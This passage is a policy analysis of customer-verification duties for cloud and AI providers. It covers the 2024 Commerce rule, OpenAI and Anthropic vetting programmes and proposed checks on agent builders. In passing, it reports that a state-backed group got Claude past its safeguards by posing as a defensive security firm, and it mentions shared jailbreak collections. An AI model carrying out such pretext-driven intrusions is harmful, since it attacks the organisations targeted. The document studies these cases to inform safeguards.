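The maximum civil penalty would be the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Wilful violations would carry a maximum fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Failing to maintain an identification programme would be a violation even if no customer did anything wrong.

The Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would cost the industry between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. It assumed that verifying one account would take a manager about 20 minutes and cost $39. The low estimate assumes that 20 companies would each have 100 new accounts a year to verify. That is only 2,000 checks a year nationwide, in a market that Commerce says four large companies dominate. A single provider with a million foreign sign-ups a year would spend $39 million on checks at Commerce's rate,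 although automation would probably reduce this.

The high estimate, by contrast, is probably too high, because it covers 1,837 companies, nearly all of them telecommunications resellers, most of which Commerce thought the rule would probably not affect. The range is therefore a poor guide to the likely cost. Commerce could not put a monetary value on the benefits.

The Commerce Department also seems to have underestimated the cost of its own work. It budgeted $409,200 for two officials to spend ten hours each on every one of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour, but those figures multiply to just over $1 million.

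### The objections

Most of the companies and groups that commented in 2021 on the burden of identifying customers expected new costs. They reported that cloud companies had no standard questions for new customers, though they normally asked for an e-mail address and a payment method. In response, Commerce proposed letting each provider design a programme suited to its size and risks. It rejected an exemption for small companies because attackers could use even a small provider to threaten a larger network. That reasoning is sound, since hackers would soon find any provider that did not check.

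Some commenters thought skilled hackers would get around identity checks. Commerce made the checks flexible but did not really answer this objection, which is strong for small accounts. A hacker needs only a cheap server for a few days and can rent one under a stolen identity. The objection is much weaker for AI training, because a customer that spends $140 million on computing power has to negotiate contracts and reserve chips, and would have trouble passing as a small American business. It might split the work among several providers, which is why Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate with each other.

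Other commenters feared that foreign customers would switch to foreign providers, or that the new duties would conflict with European and Californian privacy law. Commerce said it had tried to keep the rule consistent with those laws, and the rule would require providers to limit staff access to identity records and protect them with encryption or other methods. Excluding foreign subsidiaries might reduce the loss of business, but an American company's foreign subsidiary that rented out its own servers in Ireland would apparently have no duty to identify its customers.

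The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the proposed rule and argued that it had "a number of fatal flaws". It expected the rule to harm a wide range of companies, users who value the privacy and security of their data, and ultimately national security. The coalition has an obvious interest in avoiding the cost, but its privacy concern is reasonable because the rule would have providers record so much about each login. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but considered the proposed methods ineffective.

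Heim and colleagues see the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110, which make cloud companies record keepers, as a first step. They would extend the records to American customers who use enough computing power to train frontier models, because American companies can also produce dangerous models. The requirement would also apply to companies that train models in their own data centres, even if they treat the work as internal.

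Heim and colleagues acknowledge that customers might disguise their workloads, and that developers might move to countries with laxer rules unless other governments cooperate. Extending the duties to domestic customers would probably require a new law, because the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal concern foreign threats.

### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 13984, from his first term, still seems to be in force. A March 2026 presidential notice on the cyber emergency lists both orders but describes only Executive Order 14110 as revoked.

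The proposal is probably dormant. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. There is no clear official sign that Commerce has since issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal, but its status as of December 2026 is uncertain.

Commerce could still revive much of the proposed rule, because the identification programme and the special measures come from Executive Order 13984 of 2021. A separate order, since revoked, was the basis for the AI training reports and the explicit duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers. Commerce could try to keep the reseller duty, because the 2021 order also covers foreign "sub-lessees" of cloud services. Meanwhile, the remote access rule of November 2026 has addressed part of the concern about Chinese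 AI developers, but only for chips in data centres abroad.

### An agent builder under the rule

Suppose the 40-person network-testing firm is in Denver, has only American owners and runs its agent on rented servers. The rule would require the cloud company only to establish that the firm and its owners are American, not to ask what the agent does or who uses it.

The rule would not cover the firm's relationship with the model developer, because a firm that sends prompts to a model and receives answers is using predefined software, which is not IaaS. If the developer also rented the firm a machine to run the firm's own programs, the developer would be an IaaS provider for that service. Heim and colleagues likewise exclude ready-made models from their main proposal, though they think cloud companies' powers could help if governments decided to regulate such services.

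If the firm moved to Lisbon and had Portuguese owners, the cloud company would have to verify the firm and its owners and record their logins. The firm's 300 customers would still go unidentified, because the proposal defines a customer as someone who contracts with an IaaS provider, and these businesses buy a finished agent instead of renting servers. The Lisbon firm would count as a reseller and have to check its customers only if it let them run their own software on the machines it rented.

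The abuse-deterrence programme might affect the firm more than the identity check would. An agent that probes networks for weaknesses produces traffic much like an attacker's, so it could easily raise a red flag. The cloud provider might then ask the firm who had authorised the scan, and the firm could name the customer. But the provider would need such a programme only if it sought the exemption, and the proposal would not require the firm to record which customer had ordered the scan.

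## Customer checks that AI companies already run

OpenAI and Anthropic already check some customers under their own rules, although the 2024 cloud proposal never took effect. Most of these checks only establish who holds an account. The companies look closely at a customer's purpose when the customer wants help with advanced cybersecurity work. For that work, they also limit what an agent builder may sell to others.

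| Check | What triggers it | What the company collects | Does it examine purpose? | Does it reach the builder's customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's identity verification | Use of certain capabilities, routine checks, other safety or compliance reasons | Photo ID and perhaps a selfie; for organisations, also business details | No | No |
| Anthropic's ownership restriction | Applies to all customers | Not disclosed | No | In principle, but Anthropic has described no check |
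| OpenAI's organisation verification | Access to certain products, features or models | Business records, photo ID or both | Sometimes | No |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Application for fewer refusals on cyber work | Identity, security skills, planned work | Yes | Serving them is forbidden outside a partner programme |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Application for fewer refusals on cyber work | Identity, description of the work, proof of expertise for higher tiers | Yes | Each product needs approval, but Anthropic does not check each customer |

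### Identity checks

Anthropic began asking some users for identification in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. The checks at first covered only individuals, but Anthropic has since added businesses, which must also supply a legal name, an address and a registration number. A bank would also ask who owns the business and what the account is for, but Anthropic's list includes neither question.

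Anthropic's new privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026, covers the data from these checks. The change applies only to consumer accounts, not to business plans or the developer platform. The 40-person network-testing firm uses its model through the API, so commercial terms apply to it instead. Anthropic could still ask the firm to verify itself as a business, but the listed requirements include nothing about the firm's 300 customers.

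In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that want to use advanced models through its API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The current requirements in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* go further than Anthropic's. OpenAI may compare a company's details with official registration or tax records, screen it for risk, and ask about its activities or "intended use of OpenAI". An individual can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk.

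An organisation that fails OpenAI's verification check keeps the access it already has. So, unlike a bank's customer, a builder that prefers not to identify itself can keep using any model that does not require verification.

Honest developers can also fail identity checks. In a forum post, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer complains that OpenAI's system rejected a Taiwanese identity card because the card was in Chinese and the account was in English. The developer says the system then allowed no second attempt with a passport. Nobody has verified the complaint, but OpenAI confirms that its staff cannot override a result or explain it in detail.

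### Privacy objections

Much of the criticism of Anthropic's policy concerned face scans. CyberInsider reports that the company may collect facial geometry templates (digital measurements of a face) and that it does not specify what will trigger a check. The Miami Herald points out that Illinois law protects these templates as biometric information.

Anthropic's spokesperson said the requirement applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media. The company's published wording also allows checks as part of "routine platform integrity checks", so Anthropic has reserved the right to use the requirement more widely, even if it is applying it as narrowly as the spokesperson said.

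Users also have to trust Persona, the outside company that collects the documents and selfies for Anthropic. The newsletter SavvyMonk, which is not a strong source, describes objections to Persona over exposed code and watchlist screening, and a denial from Persona's chief executive.

Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, that Anthropic does not copy them or train models on them, and that neither company shares them for marketing. It makes an exception for valid legal demands, so a government could still obtain the images. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic also said that Persona had to delete the data in line with Anthropic's retention limits. The current version omits that sentence, though the contract or privacy policy may still require the deletion.

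An appeal route matters because Anthropic closes so many accounts. Anthropic says it banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, up from 3% in the previous six months, when it banned 1.45 million accounts. These figures cover bans for every reason, and people running fake accounts have little reason to appeal, so the success rate doesn't show how often Anthropic bans someone by mistake.

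### Restrictions on foreign ownership

Anthropic does not sell its models in China and some other places, but companies based there got access anyway, for example through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) therefore extended the ban to any company whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in such regions.

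Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how it identifies owners. The business details on its verification page would not be enough, because a Singapore registration number does not reveal a parent company in Shanghai. The rule therefore depends either on customers' honesty or on investigations that Anthropic has not described. The Decoder reports that the ban extends beyond direct customers, but if one of the network-testing firm's 300 customers were Chinese-owned, only the firm could notice.

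In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. To block only those users, Anthropic would have had to sort its users by nationality. It instead turned both models off for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

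Sorting users by nationality may still have been possible, but Anthropic was verifying the identity of only some users, and checking an account holder's passport would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig notes that people can also reach a model through company software, autonomous agents and other systems that send requests to it. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the people using its customers' products, or to make its customers find out.

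### Vetted access to cyber capabilities

Both companies train their general models to refuse some security work, or block it with separate software, because an attacker could make the same request. They relax these limits for customers who show that they are defenders. OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes the further tiers OpenAI added in April.

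The programme is now called Daybreak Access. Its Blue tier covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and its Red tier covers authorised penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's consent. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, security skills and planned work. It also considers whether an applicant would strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Individuals can apply only for Blue, and need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key.

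Organisations also make promises that resemble an end-user statement. OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian edition of its application form, gives the terms in English. The customer warrants that its answers are true and agrees to report material changes and to let only its own staff use the access. It must also cover OpenAI's losses if a third party makes a claim over a breach, without the usual limit on liability. Unlike a false export filing, a false answer is only a breach of contract, which does little to deter a criminal group with no traceable assets.

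OpenAI says it corrected a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their holders to apply again. Its explanation does not give the number of accounts or describe the fault.

OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or build it into anything they offer to others. It makes an exception for approved security companies in a partner programme, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, which may build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI has also warned of limits on access through third-party platforms, where it can see less directly who is using its models and why, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*.

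Anthropic has published more detailed rules for its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Defense Access requires an identity check, a description of the work and basic account security, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access, for penetration testing, requires proof of expertise and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

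A small testing firm with no recognised accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access. It must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also supply a redacted contract, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. A client reference lets Anthropic check the firm's claims with someone outside it.

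Approval at first covers only work on the firm's own systems. To serve customers, the firm needs separate approval for each service or product, and the rules depend on how much control the customers have:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and customers receive only finished work, such as a report. Anthropic accepts applications.
- In a constrained product, customers use a tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products only, and it must be able to retain the data.
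- In any other product, such as one that lets customers write their own prompts, the firm cannot use the program at all yet.

The network-testing firm could therefore apply to run tests itself for its 300 customers. It could give their IT staff an agent that takes their instructions only if the agent ran with the ordinary safeguards. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this restriction on the grounds that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can directly access and steer a model. A customer who can only receive a patch has far less scope for misuse, so Anthropic can worry less about who the customer is.

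The program still takes some account of the firm's customers. Applicants for a constrained product must say who uses it, though Anthropic does not ask for a list of names. In the October 2026 version of the rules, Anthropic also listed "who the work is ultimately for" as a possible reason for refusal. It said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they were more likely to pass on or repurpose the capabilities.

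A developer can vet even builders that rent its model from a cloud platform. The security company NopSec says in its own announcement that Anthropic vetted it and let its platform, which runs Claude through Amazon Bedrock, bypass the default blocks on legitimate security work. Anthropic now restricts this vetting program on Bedrock because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of safety alerts that the program normally requires.

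Vetted customers give up some privacy. Anthropic retains their data by default to watch for misuse, which creates the kind of store of customer data that the Cato Institute warns about. Anthropic already exempts some organisations from retention, and it plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

### Fraudulent accounts and false stories

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. They allegedly used distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges:

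| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Shared payment methods; identical and synchronised traffic; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its product plans |

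Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed some of its findings. It relied mostly on behaviour, payment and network data, and learned the identities at the end of its investigation rather than from what the account holders had declared.

Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, which an ordinary business could easily exceed. Individual prompts, such as a request for careful data analysis, could also look harmless. The pattern emerged only when tens of thousands of similar prompts arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, so checking one customer at a time would probably have missed it.

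The accused companies were in effect nested customers, because they bought access through proxy services, which resell it without Anthropic's permission. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. The networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and cloud platforms, and replaced each account Anthropic banned.

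Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Programmes that reward a stated purpose attract people who lie about their purpose. But Anthropic made its accusation two months before it began identity checks, so the episode does not show how well those checks work. Requiring a physical document and a live selfie for every account would make a network of 20,000 accounts much more expensive to run, but Anthropic asks only some users for them.

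GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, also lied about its purpose in an espionage campaign. The group persuaded Claude that it was a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. It then tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the work on its own.

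Behaviour was again the first signal. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and then investigated. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and added software to recognise similar misuse, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

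The group made its false claim to the model, which could not check it. An application for Red Team Access would have required certificates and evidence of real clients. A state-backed group could forge these or take over a genuine firm, but either would take longer than typing a claim into a prompt.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Fortune (2026) reported the copying claims as allegations, and TechInformed reported that none of the three Chinese companies had responded publicly by the time its article was published. According to Just Security, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, which provides some corroboration. But OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek, and Anthropic used its announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

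There is even less outside confirmation of the GTG-1002 campaign. The law firm and the magazine relied on Anthropic's report. The organisations that Anthropic notified could check parts of the report against their own records, but only Anthropic has the prompts and the account data. The company has continued to publish such cases. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 group labels for Anthropic's September 2026 report.

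## Which features would transfer to agent builders

Export control, bank due diligence, the 2024 cloud proposal and the remote access rule divide the work of checking customers differently:

| | Export control | Bank due diligence | 2024 cloud proposal | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The exporter; BIS for licences and visits | The bank | The cloud provider and its foreign resellers | The chip seller, using the data centre's records |
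| Whom they check | The buyer and the end user | The account holder and its beneficial owners | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners | Foreign data centres and their customers |
| Trigger | An item that needs a licence, or a red flag | A new account, a suspicion or doubtful identity data | A foreign customer's account, or the training of a large AI model | A shipment of advanced chips to a foreign data centre, or a later change of use |
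| Nested customers | Yes, the end user signs a statement | Usually not, unless they open accounts at the bank or can direct payments | Only those of foreign resellers | Yes, including indirect users |
| What they monitor | A few shipments, by official visit | Payments through the account | Whether customers' details are still accurate; large training runs | Changes of use, if the seller hears of them |
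| Sanction | Fines, prison, refused licences, listing | A closed account; fines for the bank and, rarely, loss of its licence | A closed account; fines or prison; bans on persons or countries | Loss of chip supply; the usual export penalties |

Export control and the remote access rule cover end users as well as direct buyers, but nobody routinely monitors what end users do afterwards. A bank monitors payments as they happen but usually checks only its own customers. A useful check on agent builders would have to cover the builder's customers, who choose the agent's targets, and monitor the agent while it runs, which is when any harm happens.

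Suppose the 40-person firm with the network-testing agent has 300 customers, and three of them cause trouble. A ransomware gang signs up as a fictitious logistics company. A real haulage company uses the agent on a rival's network to steal its price list. An accountancy practice mistypes a range of network addresses, and the agent starts probing a hospital's network.

The next table ranks seven features by how well they would transfer to this firm, based first on whether each could work with existing institutions and then on how much of the trouble it would have caught.

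| Rank | Feature | Who would do it | What it would have caught | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signed statement of use | Customers sign, the firm verifies | The haulier, the accountants and most of the gang's attacks | Limits that the agent's software can enforce |
| 2 | Heavier checks for riskier capabilities | The developer vets the firm, the firm sorts its customers | Probably the gang and the haulier, before they could break in | An agreed list of risky capabilities |
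| 3 | Duties passed on to the firm's customers | The firm, under its contract with the developer | Nobody directly, but it makes the firm do the other checks | A developer willing to cut off a careless firm |
| 4 | Verified identity and ownership | The developer for the firm, the firm for its customers | The gang, if its papers were poor | Reliable registers of companies and owners |
| 5 | Independent testing | An outside auditor | A firm that skips its checks | A written standard |
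| 6 | Records and confidential reports | The firm | The haulier's repeated attempts | A government office and protection from lawsuits |
| 7 | Shared lists of refused parties | Model developers together | The gang's next account | Clear antitrust rules and a right of appeal |

### A signed statement of use

The Dubai workshop's promise to make only airliner parts is hard to police, because the machine tool will cut whatever the operator wants. A promise to the network-testing firm would be easier to police. Each customer would sign a statement listing the networks it owns or has permission to test, and the agent's software would refuse to touch any others. The firm could easily verify much of the list by asking the customer to publish a short code on its servers or in its domain's records, which normally only the owner can do. If a network belonged to someone else, the firm could telephone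 the owner to confirm permission.

The haulier would fail this test because it could not publish a code on its rival's servers. The accountants would fail because of their typing error, before the agent reached the hospital. The gang would also fail, unless it had already broken into its victim's servers and could publish the code there.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a similar check for agents that handle money, called "Know Your Agent". It covers the agent's identity, its capabilities, its authority, the evidence linking each action to an instruction, and who can stop or reverse an action. Authority, which includes the accounts and permissions the agent holds and how much it may spend, comes closest to a statement of use. The paper also recommends continuing monitoring, because an agent may change its tools or switch to another company's model after the check.

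*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes putting the limits in a credential that the agent carries, so that an organisation dealing with the agent can check them before giving it access. The hospital could then turn away the accountants' agent even if the firm's software had failed. However, the scheme has the same adoption problem as other agent identifiers.

The statement ranks first because it could work better for this agent than it does for machine tools, and it needs no new public body. It transfers less well to agents whose permitted use is hard to write as a limit. A firm selling an agent that writes sales e-mails could cap the number of messages or restrict who receives them, but neither limit would stop a customer from lying in the e-mails, so the statement would be little more than a promise.

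### Heavier checks for riskier capabilities

Export control sorts goods by what they can do, and banks give risky customers a closer look. For the network-testing agent, the equivalent is to sort the agent's functions:

- To list a network's open ports, a customer would need only a basic identity check.
- To test for known weaknesses, it would also need an approved list of networks.
- To run attack code or log in with captured passwords, it would need a qualified person in charge and the owner's written permission for each test.
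- Anything that leaves software behind on the tested machines would be for the firm's own staff to run.

The model developer would decide which functions the firm may offer, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for advanced cyber work. The firm would then sort its 300 customers. Approval for the riskier functions could expire after a year. According to RegTech Analyst's *Inside the 2026 KYC/AML outlook for financial institutions*, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation requires reviews at least every year for higher-risk customers and every five years for others.

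Under these rules, the gang and the haulier could have obtained a list of open ports, which free tools also provide. To get more help, they would have had to forge an owner's permission and produce a qualified tester. Those requirements would stop many opportunists, though probably not a well-organised group.

Nobody has yet agreed on which capabilities belong on the list. The closest thing is a set of examples in an information-sharing agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy among the "capabilities of concern". These are broad subjects, and an export-control list with entries as vague as "machine tools" would be useless. For now each developer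 sets its own limits, and a builder that one developer refuses can try another with looser rules. NIST or BIS could write a common list, but would have to revise it often.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents register in a new corporate form before taking economically significant actions, and that businesses dealing with them verify their credentials. A lighter version would apply these duties only in areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, much as banks face stricter identity rules than coffee shops. Sorting by sector makes sense for an agent that gives medical advice but works poorly for network testing, because the same scanner can test a bakery's network or a power station's. Sorting by the agent's functions would work better, and the developer can see some of those functions in the commands its model produces.

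### Duties passed on to the firm's customers

Under the remote access rule, chip sellers expect data centres to check their own customers. According to the National Law Review article on the rule, anyone who ships covered chips without a licence must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. A model developer could write similar terms into its contract with the network-testing firm, requiring it to identify its 300 customers, collect their statements, keep logs and suspend anyone who breaks the rules.

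Such a contract gives the firm a commercial reason to question customers it would rather not annoy, though it doesn't directly catch anyone. Basic verification is affordable. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that each account would take 20 minutes and cost $39. At that rate, verifying 300 customers would take 100 hours and cost $11,700, and verifying their networks would cost more.

One of the 300 might be an IT contractor that looks after 50 small businesses and runs the agent on their networks. Banking rules offer a sensible limit on whom the firm should have to identify. American banks must identify a higher-risk foreign bank's customers if those customers can direct payments through the foreign bank's account with them. Similarly, the firm would have to identify anyone who can give the agent orders. If the 50 businesses only received a report, the firm would need proof that they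 had agreed to the test but would not have to open a file on each one. If the contractor gave them logins to the agent, the firm would have to identify them.

Under banking law, a bank remains responsible when it delegates customer checks to a technology firm that has no federal regulator. Agent builders have no such regulator either, so by the same reasoning a model developer would remain responsible for checks it delegates to a builder, even if the builder cheats. The developer would then have a strong reason to audit builders, but also a reason to drop small ones altogether.

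A developer has to be willing to cut off a paying customer, even though developers compete for builders. A law that applied to all developers would remove the advantage of being lenient. If the firm rented the developer's model through Amazon, Amazon's contract would need the same terms, because the developer might have no contract with the firm.

### Verified identity and ownership

The developer would verify the firm and its owners, as a bank does with a business customer. The firm would verify its 300 customers and the staff who can give the agent orders. Much of the technology already exists. OpenAI and Anthropic verify some business customers, and *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, reports that remote sign-up and biometric checks are making verification simpler.

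The gang might fail an identity check, because a logistics company that doesn't exist has no registration, and the photo in a stolen passport may not match the selfie. The haulier and the accountants would pass, because they are who they claim to be. Their verified names could later help the police or the rival's lawyers find out whose agent had been in the network. Identity checks rank fourth because they are cheap and largely available but would have prevented only one of the three incidents, and only if the gang was careless.

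Ownership checks would transfer less well. Like a bank, the firm would mostly have to accept what the customer said about who owns it, but it would have only network tests to compare that answer with, not years of payments. For this agent, ownership matters mainly if the customer might be a front for a barred foreign company, so a check at sign-up would do little for most of the 300 customers.

The customer may also be an agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security problems in commerce between AI agents, notes that know-your-customer rules assume a human account holder, which raises the question of who the customer is when an agent controls an account and makes payments independently. Criminals could use long chains of such agents to hide the ultimate owner. The network-testing firm could face the same problem if a customer's purchasing software subscribed and ordered a scan. The practical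 answer is to treat the person or company behind the software as the customer, and to refuse software that cannot identify that person or company.

### Independent testing of the checks

Banks must arrange independent tests of their anti-money-laundering programmes. For the network-testing firm, an outside auditor could compare the agent's logs with the approved networks, try to sign up as a fake company, and read a random sample of customer files.

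Such a sample is much more likely to expose a careless firm than a particular bad customer. If the firm had failed to verify the networks of 30 of its 300 customers, an auditor who read 30 files would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one failure, but only a 10% chance of reading the haulier's file.

The developer's own programme needs testing even more, because thousands of builders may depend on it. The FRONTIER Act's yearly outside audits would mainly cover catastrophic risks. An auditor could examine customer checks if a developer's risk framework included them, but the bill doesn't require that.

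Both kinds of audit depend on a written standard. Without one, an auditor can only confirm that a firm followed its own manual, however weak the manual is. A yearly audit could easily cost a small builder more than the $11,700 of identity checks it was meant to test. Developers could reduce this cost by accepting the same audit, so that a firm using three companies' models didn't have to pay for three. A firm that chooses its own auditor has a strong incentive to pick a lenient one.

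Independent testing ranks fifth because the idea itself transfers easily but there is not yet an agreed programme to test.

### Records and confidential reports

The network-testing firm would record who ordered each run, which networks the agent touched and which commands it issued. This record-keeping transfers well because the firm's own software can produce the data. After a theft at the rival company, investigators would be able to use the records to trace it to the haulier.

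The equivalent of a bank's suspicious-activity report would be a confidential report on a customer that kept asking to test networks it could not show it owned. The haulier might have revealed itself through such requests before it got in. If the gang had tried several builders in turn, an office that received all the builders' reports could have connected the attempts.

The United States seems to have no office with that job. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accepts voluntary reports of cyber incidents, and in November 2026 it introduced a more detailed form to help it link related attacks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). But these reports usually come from organisations that were attacked, and they describe the attacks, not a supplier's doubtful customers. A rule still under White House review on 11 November would require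 companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report substantial incidents within 72 hours. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule is likely to exempt most small businesses. That would probably include the 40-person firm.

The White House also runs Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which AI companies take part. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes it as helping companies and the government validate and fix software vulnerabilities. It was not set up to collect reports on customers.

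Legal protection is also incomplete. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of an attack with each other or with the government. It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, and industry groups want an extension through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The law would probably protect a firm that shares the network address behind an attack, but it might not protect one that shares its suspicions about a customer's motives, and a wrongly reported customer could sue. On 12 November, President Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it adopted no rule, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes,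 2026).

Technology companies already report one kind of customer misconduct. Heim and colleagues point out that laws against child sexual abuse material require cloud companies to report it. Anthropic publishes how many such reports it sends to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). This material is illegal no matter who has it, so the company can recognise what it must report. A network scan is harder to judge because it may be lawful or criminal depending on whether the network's owner agreed to it.

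Banks have a similar difficulty with their newer monitoring software. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) notes that there is often no stable definition of suspicious behaviour in advance. Older software flags payments that match a known sign of risk, while AI systems flag those that resemble patterns in past data, and those patterns change. A reporting duty for agent builders could avoid much of this difficulty by starting with a single precise trigger, such as a customer's second attempt to test a network after failing to show ownership. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises against broad definitions in incident reporting, warning that they would produce enough reports to obscure the serious ones. Banks' defensive filing suggests the warning is justified. However, the Forum's members have an interest in narrow duties because they would have to do the reporting.

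### Shared lists and data-sharing among AI companies

Exporters all use BIS's public lists, but banks can also share information privately. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks that register with FinCEN tell each other about suspected laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. The equivalent for agents would be a list, shared among model developers, of the builders and end users they had refused. The list would have caught the gang when it moved to a second builder, provided the gang reused a name, a payment card or a server, but it would not have stopped the gang from opening its first account.

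AI companies already share some data about abuse. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information on flaws in models, threats to models and capabilities of concern. The participants in its pilot phase are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's examples of threats include "potential threat actors", so one member can apparently tell another whom it suspects. Recipients may use the information only for specified safety and security purposes, including detecting threats and profiling attackers.

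The agreement is much narrower than a shared list of refused customers. It defines a threat as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. The gang's conduct might count as a threat if it had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards. The haulier used a working agent against another company's network, which is not an attack on the model. The agreement seems best suited to cases like that of the Chinese developers that allegedly copied Anthropic's models. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to stop such copying.

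The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It says the exchange has made models safer but gives no figures or specific cases, so outsiders cannot tell how often a warning from one company has helped another. The Forum plans to let other frontier developers take part, though the 40-person firm would still be excluded. The expansion would help because xAI, for example, is not among the Forum's six members. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored xAI 25% for sharing information with other companies and governments, partly because xAI had written only that it "may" do so.

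Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to a shared list of refused builders than to exchanging jailbreaks. In a 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat data were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered technical data such as attack signatures, not competitively sensitive information such as prices or customers. A list of refused builders contains customer information. If the developers also agreed to refuse everyone on it, a builder could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

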